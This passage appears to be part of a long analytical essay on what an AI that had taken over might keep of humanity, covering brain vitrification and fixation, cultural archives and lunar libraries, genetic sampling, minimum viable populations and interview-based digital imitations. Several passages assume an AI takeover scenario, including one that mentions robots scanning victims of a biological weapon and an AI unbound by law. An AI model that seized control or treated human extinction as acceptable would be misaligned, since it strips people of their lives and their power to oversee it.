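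The other method uses *vitrification* without fixation. Freezing normally destroys tissue because ice crystals tear the cells, but with enough antifreeze and fast enough cooling, the water sets like glass instead. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) did this with tissue from adult mice in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*. According to the research digest Neurobriefs (2026), they cooled slices of hippocampus to −196°C, stored them at −150°C for up to seven days and rewarmed them. The neurons began signalling again, and their synapses could still strengthen with use. This is good evidence that the machinery for forming memories survived, but testing a slice in a dish cannot show whether it still holds an old memory. The team also tried to vitrify whole brains, though they did not revive an animal, according to ECOticias' *Scientists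 have succeeded in reactivating a mouse's hippocampus*.

*Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes experiments in which worms learned a behaviour, went through cryopreservation and still showed the behaviour after revival. No other animal has passed this test. One of the paper's authors ran the experiments, and no independent group has repeated them. Worms also have far fewer neurons to protect than people do.

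Speed matters for both methods because once the heart stops, cells begin to break down and clots block the vessels that should carry the chemicals. In the best animal experiments, researchers start while the animal is deeply anaesthetised and its heart is still beating. As far as Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues know, doctors cannot legally do this to people. An AI that had taken over would not have to follow the law, but it would have to reach people before they died. In the AI 2027 scenario, robots scan the victims of a biological weapon, and anyone they reached many hours after death might already have lost much of what the scan was meant to save.

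A preserved brain also contains the person's genome. Everyone's brains would fit in a cube about 215 metres on a side (own calculation). A brain cannot be copied as data can, so until the AI scans it, an accident could destroy the only record of that person. If the cooling failed, a vitrified brain would begin to decay soon after it warmed up, while a fixed one would keep much of its structure for far longer. An AI that expected to rely on emulation might therefore prefer fixation, even though it rules out restarting the original brain.

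## Storing only cultural corpora

An AI has to scan brains and sequence DNA before it can store them, but much of human culture is already data, which the AI could copy exactly without knowing which synapses matter. A cultural corpus would still omit most of what people have said and done, because nobody recorded it, and a reader may be unable to revive a language, craft or religion from the records that exist.

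### From one encyclopaedia to every disk

*What is the size of Wikipedia* (Kiwix, 2022) puts the bare text of the English Wikipedia at about 20 gigabytes and a readable version with images at 91. In print, the text would fill nearly 3,100 large volumes. The English edition had about 6.5 million articles in 2022 and has about 7 million now. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) counts over 66 million articles across all languages, but Wikipedia has editions in only about 350 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

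Books take up about a thousand times as much space. Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022), in *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, allow 2 megabytes each for 30 million books, or 60 terabytes. The book count comes from a database of ISBNs, which publishers adopted only around 1970, so it misses many older books. Google counted about 130 million distinct books in 2010, which would take 260 terabytes at 2 megabytes each (own calculation). Ezell and colleagues also allow 84.5 terabytes for journal articles and 1.1 petabytes for 540,000 films.

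The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, is much larger. Edwards (2026), who manages its infrastructure, reports over 210 petabytes of unique data. The archive includes a trillion web pages, 56 million texts, 13 million audio items and 1.3 million pieces of software. TechRadar's *Internet Archive reaches new 1-trillion page landmark* puts the web pages alone at more than 100 petabytes, or about 100 kilobytes each (own calculation). Divided among everyone alive, the whole archive comes to 25 megabytes per person, a fifth of one person's memory as estimated by Landauer's method (own calculation).

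The largest possible corpus is everything on the world's disks, tapes and memory chips. IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026* gives a total capacity of 7.9 zettabytes for 2021. The estimate of 16 zettabytes for 2025, mentioned earlier in connection with brain images, fits the rate at which manufacturers add capacity. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) reports that manufacturers shipped about 1.6 zettabytes of hard disks and 1 zettabyte of flash memory in 2025. But these figures include empty space, and many files are copies of the same films and programs, so the unique contents might take up far less.

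| Corpus | Size | Mostly missing |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia, text only | 20 gigabytes | Anything without a published source |
| All published books | 260 terabytes | Speech, and people nobody wrote about |
| Internet Archive | 210 petabytes | Private messages and pages behind logins |
| All digital storage | up to 16 zettabytes | Whatever nobody recorded or somebody deleted |

### Whose lives are missing

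Wikipedia's editors ask for published sources, so a grandmother who knew her village's stories has no article unless somebody wrote about her. Perhaps 3,000 of the world's languages have no established writing system. Their speakers may appear in books and films, but usually in another language. Most of the roughly 117 billion people ever born died before anyone could record sound.

Archives also keep what institutions publish more reliably than what people tell each other. Internet Archive's *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025) describes an effort to save more than 400 million pages and 2 million videos that the US government had published. No comparable project collects everyday family conversations.

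The world's disks cover private life much better, since they contain billions of people's photographs and messages. But Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC* (2021) reports that less than 2% of the new data created in 2020 survived into 2021, though much of the rest was temporary copies, such as films that people downloaded, watched and deleted. Many of the remaining files are encrypted, and an AI that can't break the encryption can't read them without the keys.

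Ezell and colleagues want curators to seek out knowledge that is missing from existing databases, including technical processes and cultural knowledge that nobody has written down. They point to the Golden Records on the two Voyager probes, whose contents depended on who chose them. An AI could build a fuller corpus by interviewing people, but only while they were alive.

### A message for 100 million years

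*Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) contains the most detailed design for such a record. The design is meant to give humanity a chance of returning after extinction. If some humans survive a catastrophe, a new civilisation might arise in about 10,000 years. If none do, another animal lineage might produce one in roughly 100 million years. Most human traces on Earth would be gone by then, so Turchin and Denkenberger propose burying a message on the Moon, where the ground changes much more slowly.

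The message starts with lessons in a human language, probably using pictures and films. It then gives its readers reasons to believe that bringing humans back would be safe, fair and in their own interest. In return, they would get scientific data and an account of how humanity died. Turchin and Denkenberger also suggest a recorder on the Moon that would save about 100 kilobytes of news a day until transmissions from Earth stopped. They describe the arrangement as a trade between civilisations that never meet, and admit that the readers could take the information without bringing anyone back.

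The rest of the message is for the reconstruction itself:

- DNA sequences from hundreds of people, to guard against inbreeding
- dried blood or other tissue, in case the cells of future species read DNA differently
- frozen embryos and seeds, which would probably not stay viable but could still be studied
- books, films, scientific data and a snapshot of the internet

Their minimum for the digital part is about 100 gigabytes. It allows 10 gigabytes for the text of the English Wikipedia, 700 megabytes for one genome and a megabyte for a typical book, with other people's genomes stored as differences from the first. They don't give a full breakdown, but the total is plausible. If 500 people's differences took 4 megabytes each, the remaining space would hold about 87,000 books (own calculation).

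Video would use up the space much faster. Ezell and colleagues allow 2 gigabytes per film, so the same space would hold just over 40 films (own calculation). This matters because Turchin and Denkenberger also want a long recording of human life and child-rearing. They say that someone raised without human culture "cannot be regarded as a true human", citing feral children as an example. DNA alone would therefore not be enough for them, and they think restoring humans would be ethical only if human culture were restored too.

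Feral children are weak evidence for this, because they lacked company as well as culture. Children grown together from stored DNA would have each other, and they might develop a language, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. They would be human by any ordinary standard, even if they knew nothing about our culture.

Recordings may also be a poor way to raise a baby. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had Mandarin speakers play with and read to nine-month-old American babies in 12 sessions. The babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds that English does not use. Other babies saw or heard recordings of the same speakers and showed no measurable learning. So films of parents talking could show a non-human carer what to do, but the carer would still have to respond to the child.

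### What has reached the Moon

Ezell and colleagues propose a backup for people already living on the Moon when disaster strikes Earth, which avoids most of the problems of a 100-million-year message. Those settlers would know human languages, could maintain the equipment and would reproduce naturally. The backup would include books, articles, films, satellite images and the DNA of other species, about 10.7 petabytes in total, of which books, articles and films make up 1.2 petabytes (own calculation). A laser would send updates from Earth. Sending a year's new books, articles and films would take about six days at a speed NASA has already demonstrated (own calculation).

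Nobody has built that system, but the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, has been sending smaller libraries into space. In Scientific American's *DNA-Coded “Lunar Library” Aims to Preserve Civilization for Millennia*, the foundation's co-founder Nova Spivack explains that the first layer holds pictures visible through a fairly weak microscope. The pictures show the finder how to build the devices needed to read the digital layers. Spivack assumes that the finder is at least as intelligent as humans and has eyes that see the same light.

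The foundation's first library to reach the Moon was on Beresheet, an Israeli lander that crashed in April 2019. The successor library flew on Astrobotic's Peregrine lander and, according to the company, held more than 60 million pages and a key to 5,000 languages. Peregrine leaked propellant soon after launch in January 2024 and never reached the Moon, according to *SpaceX Falcon Heavy launch of private Griffin moon lander delayed to 2026*.

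A third attempt the following month succeeded. The Odysseus lander carried a library of 30 million pages (TechSpot, *The Odysseus lunar lander's payload included a 30-million page library*). Pappalardo (2024), in *U.S. returns to the moon as NASA's Odysseus successfully touches down*, reports that the lander tipped sideways after landing, but this shouldn't matter to the library, which is made of nickel. Arch Mission Foundation's *Galactic Legacy Archive (Intuitive Machines, 2024)* lists the English Wikipedia, language data and David Copperfield's magic secrets among the contents, and says there is no DNA. The foundation counts 41 layers at two sites on the Moon. Odysseus carried 16 of them, and the other 25 appear to be from the crash.

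Astrobotic says another lander, Griffin-1, is due to carry a "Galactic Library to Preserve Humanity". The launch may have slipped to January 2027 or later, according to sorae's *月着陸船「グリフィン1」、打ち上げは2027年1月以降に延期か* (2026).

The foundation projects that its library could last up to 5 billion years, but Turchin and Denkenberger expect small meteorites to destroy a lander on the surface within about 10 million years. They also consider a visible beacon the most important part of any message, and Odysseus has no beacon other than its own wreck. Still, an AI that interpreted preserving humanity loosely enough as preserving its culture could meet that goal for now by leaving Odysseus alone.

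The Odysseus library also contains the Rosetta Project's archive of world languages, according to the Long Now Foundation's *A Lunar Library* (2024). Turchin and Denkenberger doubted the value of an earlier Rosetta disk with about a thousand translations of Genesis, because they thought it would not help bring back humans or their culture. That seems too harsh, since a reader who had learned one language from the picture lessons could use the translations to start on the others.

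### Bringing back a language

Hebrew is the best-known case of a language returning to everyday speech. It had stopped being anyone's mother tongue by about 200 CE. Eliezer Ben-Yehuda moved to Jerusalem in 1881 and raised his son to speak only Hebrew, and within a few decades whole communities were doing the same. But Jews had never stopped praying, studying and writing letters in Hebrew, and traders from different countries sometimes spoke it to each other, so the people who revived it could already read it aloud. They also brought habits from Yiddish and other mother tongues, which is why some linguists consider modern Hebrew a hybrid.

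The revival of Wampanoag, a Native American language from Massachusetts, came closer to relying on documents alone. No one had spoken the language for more than a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird began to reconstruct it in the 1990s from a seventeenth-century Bible translation, land deeds and letters. She filled gaps by comparing it with related languages, and her daughter grew up speaking it. A written corpus can therefore be enough to restart a language, at least when the readers are human, already know a language the documents were translated from, and can consult related languages that are still spoken.

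Without such help, a script can remain undeciphered. Human scholars worked on Linear A, from Bronze Age Crete, for more than a century without deciphering it. They could pronounce many of its signs, because a later script that Michael Ventris deciphered in 1952 shares them, but they did not recognise the language. The surviving Linear A texts contain fewer than 10,000 signs. The inscriptions of the Indus Valley average about five signs each, and no known text translates any of them into a familiar language.

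A greater intelligence may not be able to make up for such a small corpus. In 1949 Shannon showed how long a coded message must be before only one solution is likely to fit:

length needed = bits in the key ÷ redundancy per letter

A code that swaps each letter of English for another has 26! possible keys, which is 88 bits. English letters are predictable enough to carry about 3.2 bits of redundancy each, so about 28 letters of coded text are enough to work out the key (own calculation). This works only for a reader who knows English well enough to recognise a sensible answer. A reader who doesn't know the language also has to work out its vocabulary and grammar from the same few signs, and many readings may fit equally well.

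The Internet Archive would be much easier to decipher than Linear A. It has billions of pages, dictionaries, translations, and films in which people point at things and name them. An AI that had never seen a human language could probably learn many of the larger ones from it. A language with a single recorded story and no translation might stay as obscure as Linear A.

### Knowing more than anyone can tell

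*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed it up in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall stays upright by steering into a curve whose sharpness depends on the angle of lean and the square of the speed. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it does not help a beginner to balance.

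Experts also have trouble writing down what they know. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. He found none that had succeeded using only published descriptions. The successful ones had been in contact with people who had a working laser, though such contact was not always enough.

Sometimes nobody knows which detail matters. American factories stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads, around 1989. When the government needed more in the 2000s, few records and few experienced workers remained. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product was not right. They eventually discovered that the process had depended on an impurity in the original ingredients. The first manufacturers had not known this, so they could not have written it down.

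Dhaka muslin, a famously fine cotton cloth from Bengal, died out in the nineteenth century as its makers lost their market. Museums kept examples of the cloth, but the original cotton plant disappeared and nobody was left who could spin such thin thread. A team in Bangladesh has since found a similar plant and trained spinners and weavers. Their muslin is very fine, though coarser than the best of the old cloth.

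People revived both crafts partly by comparing new samples with the old product. An AI could recover many crafts the same way, probably much faster. Manners, humour and prayer are harder to recover, because only someone who grew up with them can tell whether the result is right. An AI might learn from a thousand films how far apart two Finns stand while they talk, but if it got the tone of a joke slightly wrong, no living Finn could correct it. A corpus contains only the outward signs of this kind of knowledge, though a brain record might contain the knowledge itself.

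### A language model as a stored culture

An AI could also keep a *language model*, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, and delete the texts themselves. To see how such a model compresses text, suppose it gives the first three words of a message probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Picture a line one unit long. The encoder keeps the quarter that belongs to the first word, then half of that piece for the second word, then an eighth of what remains for the third. The final piece is 1/64 of the line, and it takes about 6 bits to name a point inside it. A decoder with the same model can divide the line in the same way and read the words off. In general,

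file size in bits ≈ log₂(1/p₁) + log₂(1/p₂) + …

where each p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Developers train language models to make this same sum small, so a model that predicts better also compresses better.

In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion *parameters* (numbers adjusted during training). It reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 83 megabytes, compared with 323 megabytes for gzip. The model takes up about 140 gigabytes, so this method saves space only for a large corpus. If 130 million books each contained a megabyte of text and compressed as well as Wikipedia, the books and the model together would take up about 11 terabytes (own calculation).

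That method loses nothing, because the AI keeps the compressed files. A model without the files is a *lossy* record, from which the originals can be only partly recovered. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings of bits to measure how much models can memorise. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The models memorised about 3.6 bits per parameter.

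Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, it could memorise about 180 gigabytes (own calculation), though Morris and colleagues tested much smaller models and the rate may differ. Its training text was about 15 trillion *tokens*, or pieces of words. If a token is four letters and each letter carries one bit, as Shannon estimated, the model could memorise about 2.4% of the information in that text (own calculation).

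How much survives varies greatly from text to text, because models retain best what appears most often in their training data. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that a smaller version of Llama 3.1 had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, but that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. A woman's only blog post about her mother's funeral might change the parameters very slightly, but nobody could recover it from them.

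The other texts survive mostly as general patterns, such as the grammar of the larger languages, common facts, and how people usually complain, flirt or argue about politics. Training rewards correct predictions averaged over all the text, so it favours the languages and opinions that appear most often. Here too, choosing the distortion measure means choosing what to lose, even if the developers never thought of it that way.

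Unlike a library, a language model can answer a learner's questions and correct their mistakes, so it supplies some of the knowledge needed to interpret what it stores. But it also makes things up, and once the originals are gone, the learner may have no way to tell a real proverb from an invented one. A cautious AI would keep both the model and the compressed texts, which together would still take far less space than the Internet Archive.

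### Which readings a corpus could serve

A corpus best suits the knowledge reading. An AI that wants facts about humans to stay available could keep the Internet Archive and leave it unread for a million years. The archive would lack whatever nobody recorded, so the AI might want to interview some people first, especially speakers of unwritten languages.

If preserving humanity means continuing its culture, whether a cultural corpus is enough depends on who has to continue it. If machines count, an AI could write new songs in Yoruba and hold services for every religion in the archive. But it would have to guess at much of the tacit knowledge, and the result could drift far from anything people would recognise. If only humans count, the corpus also needs a genome record to recreate people and carers to raise them.

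If preserving humanity means preserving the species, a cultural corpus without DNA data is not enough, except on the loosest version of that reading. A corpus can describe human bodies in detail, and an AI might design a creature to match the description, but that creature would be another version of Soares's facsimile. In practice, a full copy of the world's disks would include a small genome record, because the reference genome is freely available online. The AI would have to remove that record on purpose to end up without DNA data.

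If preserving humanity means preserving individual people, a corpus is close to useless for most of them. It contains some people's letters and videos, and an AI might imitate a few people from what they wrote or said in interviews, but most of the dead and many of the living have left almost no record.

The wishes reading has a different problem, because storing a record of what people want does not give it to them. Diaries, wills and petitions are good evidence of people's wishes, and an AI that read them would learn that most people want to go on living and want their children to be safe.

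## Keeping a representative sample of people

An AI that considered a cultural corpus too little to keep and 8.3 billion brain records too much could choose a small group of people to represent the variety among everyone else. A *living sample* is a group of people who go on with their lives and have children. A *recorded sample* is data about such a group, for example their genomes or brain states.

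A representative sample can be stored in very little data. In the earlier thousand-trait example, the full answers of 10,000 people picked at random would take 1.25 megabytes (own calculation). They would usually give the share of people with each trait to within one percentage point. They would also keep real combinations of traits, which the 750-byte list of shares lost. A random sample of 10,000 would be enough for a population of any size.

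A living sample must also survive and reproduce, which makes it harder to keep. But it already includes most of what is needed to turn the information it carries into new people, such as egg cells, wombs and adults who talk to babies.

### Catching a gene variant

Suppose that a share p of all the copies of a gene in the world carry a certain variant. Each person has two copies, so n people picked at random have 2n copies between them. Each copy lacks the variant with probability 1 − p, so all of them lack it with probability (1 − p)^(2n), and

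chance that the sample includes the variant = 1 − (1 − p)^(2n)

A random sample of about 230 people has a 99% chance of including a genetic variant found on 1% of copies of the genome. For a variant on 0.1% of copies, the same chance requires about 2,300 people, whose genomes would fit into 9 gigabytes if stored as lists of differences from a reference genome. A variant ten times rarer needs a sample about ten times larger (own calculations).

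Common variants are therefore easy to keep. *Understanding rare and common diseases in the context of human evolution* reports that the 1000 Genomes Project, which sequenced 2,504 people from 26 populations, found about 8 million variants with a frequency above 5%. A random sample of 230 people would almost certainly include all of them (own calculation). But the project also found about 64 million variants with a frequency below 0.5%. If only one living person has a mutation, an AI that picks people at random has to keep 99% of humanity to have a 99% chance of including it.

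*A variant-centric perspective on geographic patterns of human allele frequency variation* (Biddanda, Rice and Novembre, 2020) found that most genetic variants are rare and occur in only a few places. *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence* explains that rare variants tend to be young, so they have had few generations to spread. A small group that founds a new population carries only a few of the rare variants, but those can become much more common. This is why Finns have more variants at frequencies of 2 to 5% than the British do, and fewer very rare ones.

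A random sample of the world's population is likely to miss such variants. For example, in an isolated population of 50,000, 10% of the copies of a gene might carry a variant found nowhere else. Worldwide, about 6 in 10 million copies would carry it. A random sample of 2,300 people from around the world would have only a 0.3% chance of including the variant, and raising that chance to 99% would take nearly 4 million people. If the AI sampled from the isolated population instead, it would need only 22 people for the same 99% chance (own calculations).

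How widely the AI should sample depends on what the genes are for. Biddanda and colleagues also found that where two people's DNA differs, the variant is most often one that occurs all over the world. In a population descended from a few hundred people, two people's DNA would therefore differ, on average, about as much as it does today. An AI trying to collect every variant would have to sample every small population, and would still miss most of the newest mutations.

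### How a small population loses variety

A living sample can start with plenty of variety and then lose it. Geneticists measure variety by *heterozygosity*, the chance that two copies of a stretch of DNA, picked at random from the population, differ. In a population of N people there are 2N copies. Two copies in the next generation have a 1/(2N) chance of descending from the same copy in this one, in which case they are identical (ignoring new mutations). Otherwise they are as likely to differ as any two copies were before. Expected heterozygosity H therefore shrinks a little each generation:

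H after t generations = H at the start × (1 − 1/(2N))^t

The table shows how much would remain, with a generation taken as 25 to 30 years (own calculations).

| N | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 500 | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Losing rare variants barely lowers heterozygosity. Fifty people picked at random have 99% of the world's heterozygosity when the AI picks them, but the chance that they include a given variant is only 63% if its frequency is 1%, and less than 10% if its frequency is 0.1% (own calculations). So whether fifty people count as a nearly perfect sample or a very poor one depends on which distortion measure the AI chooses.

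The N in the formula is the *effective population size*, the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose variety at the same rate as the real one. In real populations some individuals have many offspring and others have none, so the effective size is usually smaller than the actual number of individuals. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an estimate, based on 102 species, that the effective size averages about a tenth of the actual number. An effective size of 5,000 could then require 50,000 people, although humans who planned their families could probably achieve a much higher ratio than wild animals.

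Conservation biologists use two rough thresholds for effective population size. *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time* explains that an effective size of 50 keeps inbreeding to about 1% per generation, which should prevent serious harm in the short term. An effective size of 500 is meant to keep enough variety for the population to adapt to new conditions. Some biologists want to double both numbers. But populations do not collapse as soon as they fall below the higher threshold. *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed* notes that hardly any livestock breeds have an effective size of 1,000, and farmers have kept many of the smaller ones going for a long time.

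Stored DNA can also restore genetic variety that a living population has lost. All black-footed ferrets alive in 2019 descended from seven animals. In 2020 scientists used cells frozen in 1988 to clone a female whose line had died out, and a second clone of her has since had young. An AI with the genomes of a few thousand people and the means to edit embryos could likewise restore variety to a very small group of living humans.

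### From 98 people to 44,000

A *minimum viable population* is the smallest population with a given chance of surviving for a given time. According to the freshwater fish paper, estimates for 102 vertebrate populations averaged 7,316 adults, with a median of 5,816. Most published figures for humans come from people planning trips to other stars, because a starship's crew may have to last for centuries without newcomers.

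*Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) gives one of the lowest figures, 98 people, based on simulations of a 6,300-year voyage to a planet of the nearest star. Each year the program removed the people who had died, paired men and women aged 32 to 40 at random, and checked that each pair could have children and were not related. Women could have three children on average until the ship was 90% full, at about 450 people. Births then stopped until deaths made room. In year 2500 of the voyage, a disaster killed 30% of the crew. About half the voyages succeeded with 25 starting couples, and all of them succeeded with 49.

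The rule about births mattered more than the size of the crew. When the program instead allowed a fixed average of two children per woman, born when she was between 35 and 40, even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years. Infertility and early deaths presumably kept births too low to replace the parents.

Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because their program leaves out mutation, natural selection and genetic drift (chance changes in how common a variant is). If all 450 people aboard counted towards the effective size, the formula gives a loss of about 18% of heterozygosity from drift alone over 175 generations (own calculation). The settlers would therefore become more genetically alike even if none of them had children with close relatives.

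At the high end, Smith (2014), in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, recommended a crew of 40,000, of whom 23,400 would be of breeding age, for a voyage of only five generations. Smith wanted far more people because he expected at least one severe catastrophe on the way and wanted the survivors to be numerous and varied enough to found a new population.

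*Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) estimates that a settlement on Mars would need at least 110 people. Its model compares the time settlers would need for all the work of staying alive with the time they have available. Larger groups do better because one person can make or repair something that several people use. The model doesn't include genetics, so the estimate doesn't show whether the settlers' great-grandchildren would be healthy.

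Hein, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *World ships*, reviewed population estimates for starships and suggested several villages rather than one, each with about 1,000 people, travelling together but able to seal themselves off from one another. In an earlier simulation of separate groups that each began with 1,000 people, one group collapsed after a random catastrophe left too few potential partners of the right age and sex. Hein, Smith and colleagues noted that early farming villages around the world averaged about 1,100 inhabitants.

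| Estimate | People at the start | What the number is for |
|---|---|---|
| John Moore, an anthropologist | 80 to 150 | Avoiding inbreeding for a few centuries, then returning to Earth |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | Avoiding inbreeding for 6,300 years under strict rules about births |
| Salotti | 110 | Having enough working hours to survive on Mars |
| Hein and colleagues | about 1,000 per village, in several villages | Surviving disasters and living in a familiar kind of society |
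| Smith | 14,000 to 44,000 | Arriving with a large and varied population after a catastrophe |

These figures differ mainly because they answer different questions. An AI looking after people on Earth could also remove many of the dangers that raise the figures, by treating diseases, moving people between villages and restoring lost genetic variants from its records. With that much care, a few hundred people might be plenty. But an AI with only a weak preference for preserving humanity may not be so attentive, and if it left people alone on a remote island, there would need to be thousands of them to be reasonably safe.

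Looking for the minimum is also risky. Mark Schwartz, a conservation scientist who reviewed *On the brink between extinction and persistence* (2008), warned that minimum figures encourage managers to keep as few animals as possible, and that mistakes at that level are particularly serious. An AI trying to satisfy a preference with the fewest resources would likewise keep as few people as possible.

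### Languages, trades and traditions

Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists 7,170 living ones in its 2026 edition. ArtsJournal's *A Language Dies Every 14 Days* says that the 3,500 smallest have 8.25 million speakers between them, or about one person in a thousand. A random sample of 10,000 people would include about ten of those speakers, so it would lose nearly all of the 3,500 languages. The AI would have to keep about 38 million randomly chosen people to have a 99% chance of including at least one speaker of a language with 1,000 speakers (own calculations).

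Sampling by group works far better. Ten speakers of every language would come to about 72,000 people, but the sample would be very unrepresentative of humanity. *Speaking out* (Hennig, 2017) cites an estimate that 3 to 4% of people speak 96% of all languages. Those people would fill 96% of the sample, while Mandarin speakers would get only ten places. The AI could add 10,000 people picked at random and record how many speakers each language had.

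Other parts of culture need the same treatment. The International Labour Organization's standard list divides the world's jobs into 436 groups, some of them very broad. The Samaritans, a religious community in Israel and the West Bank, have fewer than a thousand members, so a random sample of 10,000 people would almost certainly include none. One person can fill several places, since a Yoruba-speaking Catholic midwife counts towards a language, a religion and a job. The AI could not cover every combination, though, because languages and jobs alone make about 3 million pairs (own calculation).

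A language could also fall out of use even if the AI kept ten of its speakers. According to Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026), a language becomes endangered when its users start passing on a more dominant language to their children. In a mixed settlement of 72,000 people, parents from nearly every group would be under pressure to do that. The AI could settle each group separately, but a group of ten would soon have no unrelated partners left. Groups can intermarry and still keep their languages. In the Vaupés region of the Amazon, custom has long required many people to marry someone who speaks a different language, and the children grow up with both. The AI would still have to arrange the settlement so that people had reasons to keep speaking thousands of languages.

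Skills can disappear from a small population too. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried to explain why Tasmanians seem to have stopped making bone tools and some kinds of clothing after rising seas cut the island off from Australia. In his model, learners try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most do slightly worse than that person, but occasionally someone does better, and the next generation copies them instead. This happens less often in a small group, so difficult skills tend to decline. Other researchers dispute whether this happened in Tasmania. If the model is right, a small living sample would lose some of its hardest crafts even if it began with an expert in every one.

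A recorded sample does not change in this way. A brain record of a master weaver might still hold her skill after a million years, but at a petabyte each, 72,000 such records would take about 72 exabytes (own calculation).

### Imitations built from interviews

Researchers have been trying a method that needs far less information than a brain record. They question a person for a few hours, give the answers to a language model and ask it to reply as that person would. They often call the result a *digital twin*, though it is an imitation of the person rather than an emulation.

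The best-known experiment is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, twice, two weeks apart. The 2024 version of the study became famous for the claim that its AI imitations of the participants were 85% accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the imitations were 85% as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own earlier answers, not right 85% of the time.

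Park and colleagues have since repeated the test with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. They withheld from the model the answers it had to predict for each person.

| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details, such as age and sex | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
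| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Using someone's demographic details was barely better than giving everybody the most common answer, while the interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the remaining gap (own calculation). The transcripts averaged 6,491 words, or about 40 kilobytes, and even a random fifth of each transcript gave 67.1%. Interviews of that length with everyone alive would take roughly 320 terabytes, not much more than all published books (own calculation).

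The imitations predicted participants' actions less well than their opinions. In five games played for real money, where players could share, cooperate or keep more for themselves, the imitations predicted people's choices no better than guessing the average choice, however much information the model was given about the person.

Imitations have done less well in other tests. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) published the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used those answers to build imitations, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and misinformation. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the imitations scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for imitations that knew only 14 demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. For a given question, the correlation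 between people's answers and their imitations' answers averaged only 0.20.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why a respectable score can accompany such a weak correlation. People's answers to a question tend to lie fairly close to the average, so a model that predicts the average for everyone looks accurate. Predicting the average beat the imitations in all four datasets. The researchers then looked only at how each person differed from the average. Using questions people had answered twice, they found that 61% of this variation was stable and therefore worth predicting. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as with someone who likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The imitations recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, compared with 58% for people's own earlier answers to the same questions.

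These results contradict each other less than they seem to. Ahn and colleagues found that imitations did much better on questions about which policies people support than on other questions. The survey that Park and colleagues used has many questions about political and social attitudes, and they estimated that participants had stated or hinted at the answers to about half of the survey's questions in their interviews. The newer model may also have helped. An imitation seems to predict a woman's answers fairly well on subjects close to what she has already talked about, and to answer like an average person on other subjects. It will lack particular facts that she didn't mention, such as the name of her neighbour's dog.

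An AI trying to keep a sample of humanity may not need to be accurate about individuals. If it shuffled the imitations' answers among the people they represent, it would be wrong about every individual, but the overall spread of answers would stay the same. Groups are also often easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that interviewed nobody and correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary statistical model.

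But the groups are also distorted. Peng and colleagues found that the imitations' average answer to a question was typically about as far off as the average of ten real people picked at random. The imitations' answers were also too alike. In one of Ahn and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning (further training on human answers) fixed much of this, raising the spread of answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but it made predictions about individuals worse. In Park and colleagues' study, political ideology predicted the imitations' other attitudes too well, with an average correlation of 0.38 compared with 0.26 among the participants. A society rebuilt from these imitations would contain too few people whose other attitudes differ from those typical of their political ideology.

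Surveys cannot show whether an imitation would convince someone who knew the person. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an imitation of one of the authors from ten years of private messages. Friends and colleagues then had text conversations of up to ten minutes about problems such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. In 7 of 10 rounds, they picked the imitation over another friend pretending to be the author. When the real author took part, they picked the author over the imitation in 13 of 20 rounds. Either result could easily be due to chance, and the rules discouraged the obvious test of asking about shared memories.

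None of these experiments followed an imitation for years to see whether it changed as the person did. They also tested what people say and choose far more than what they can do. An interview with a surgeon might capture her politics and sense of humour, but hardly any of her surgical skill.

### The people left out

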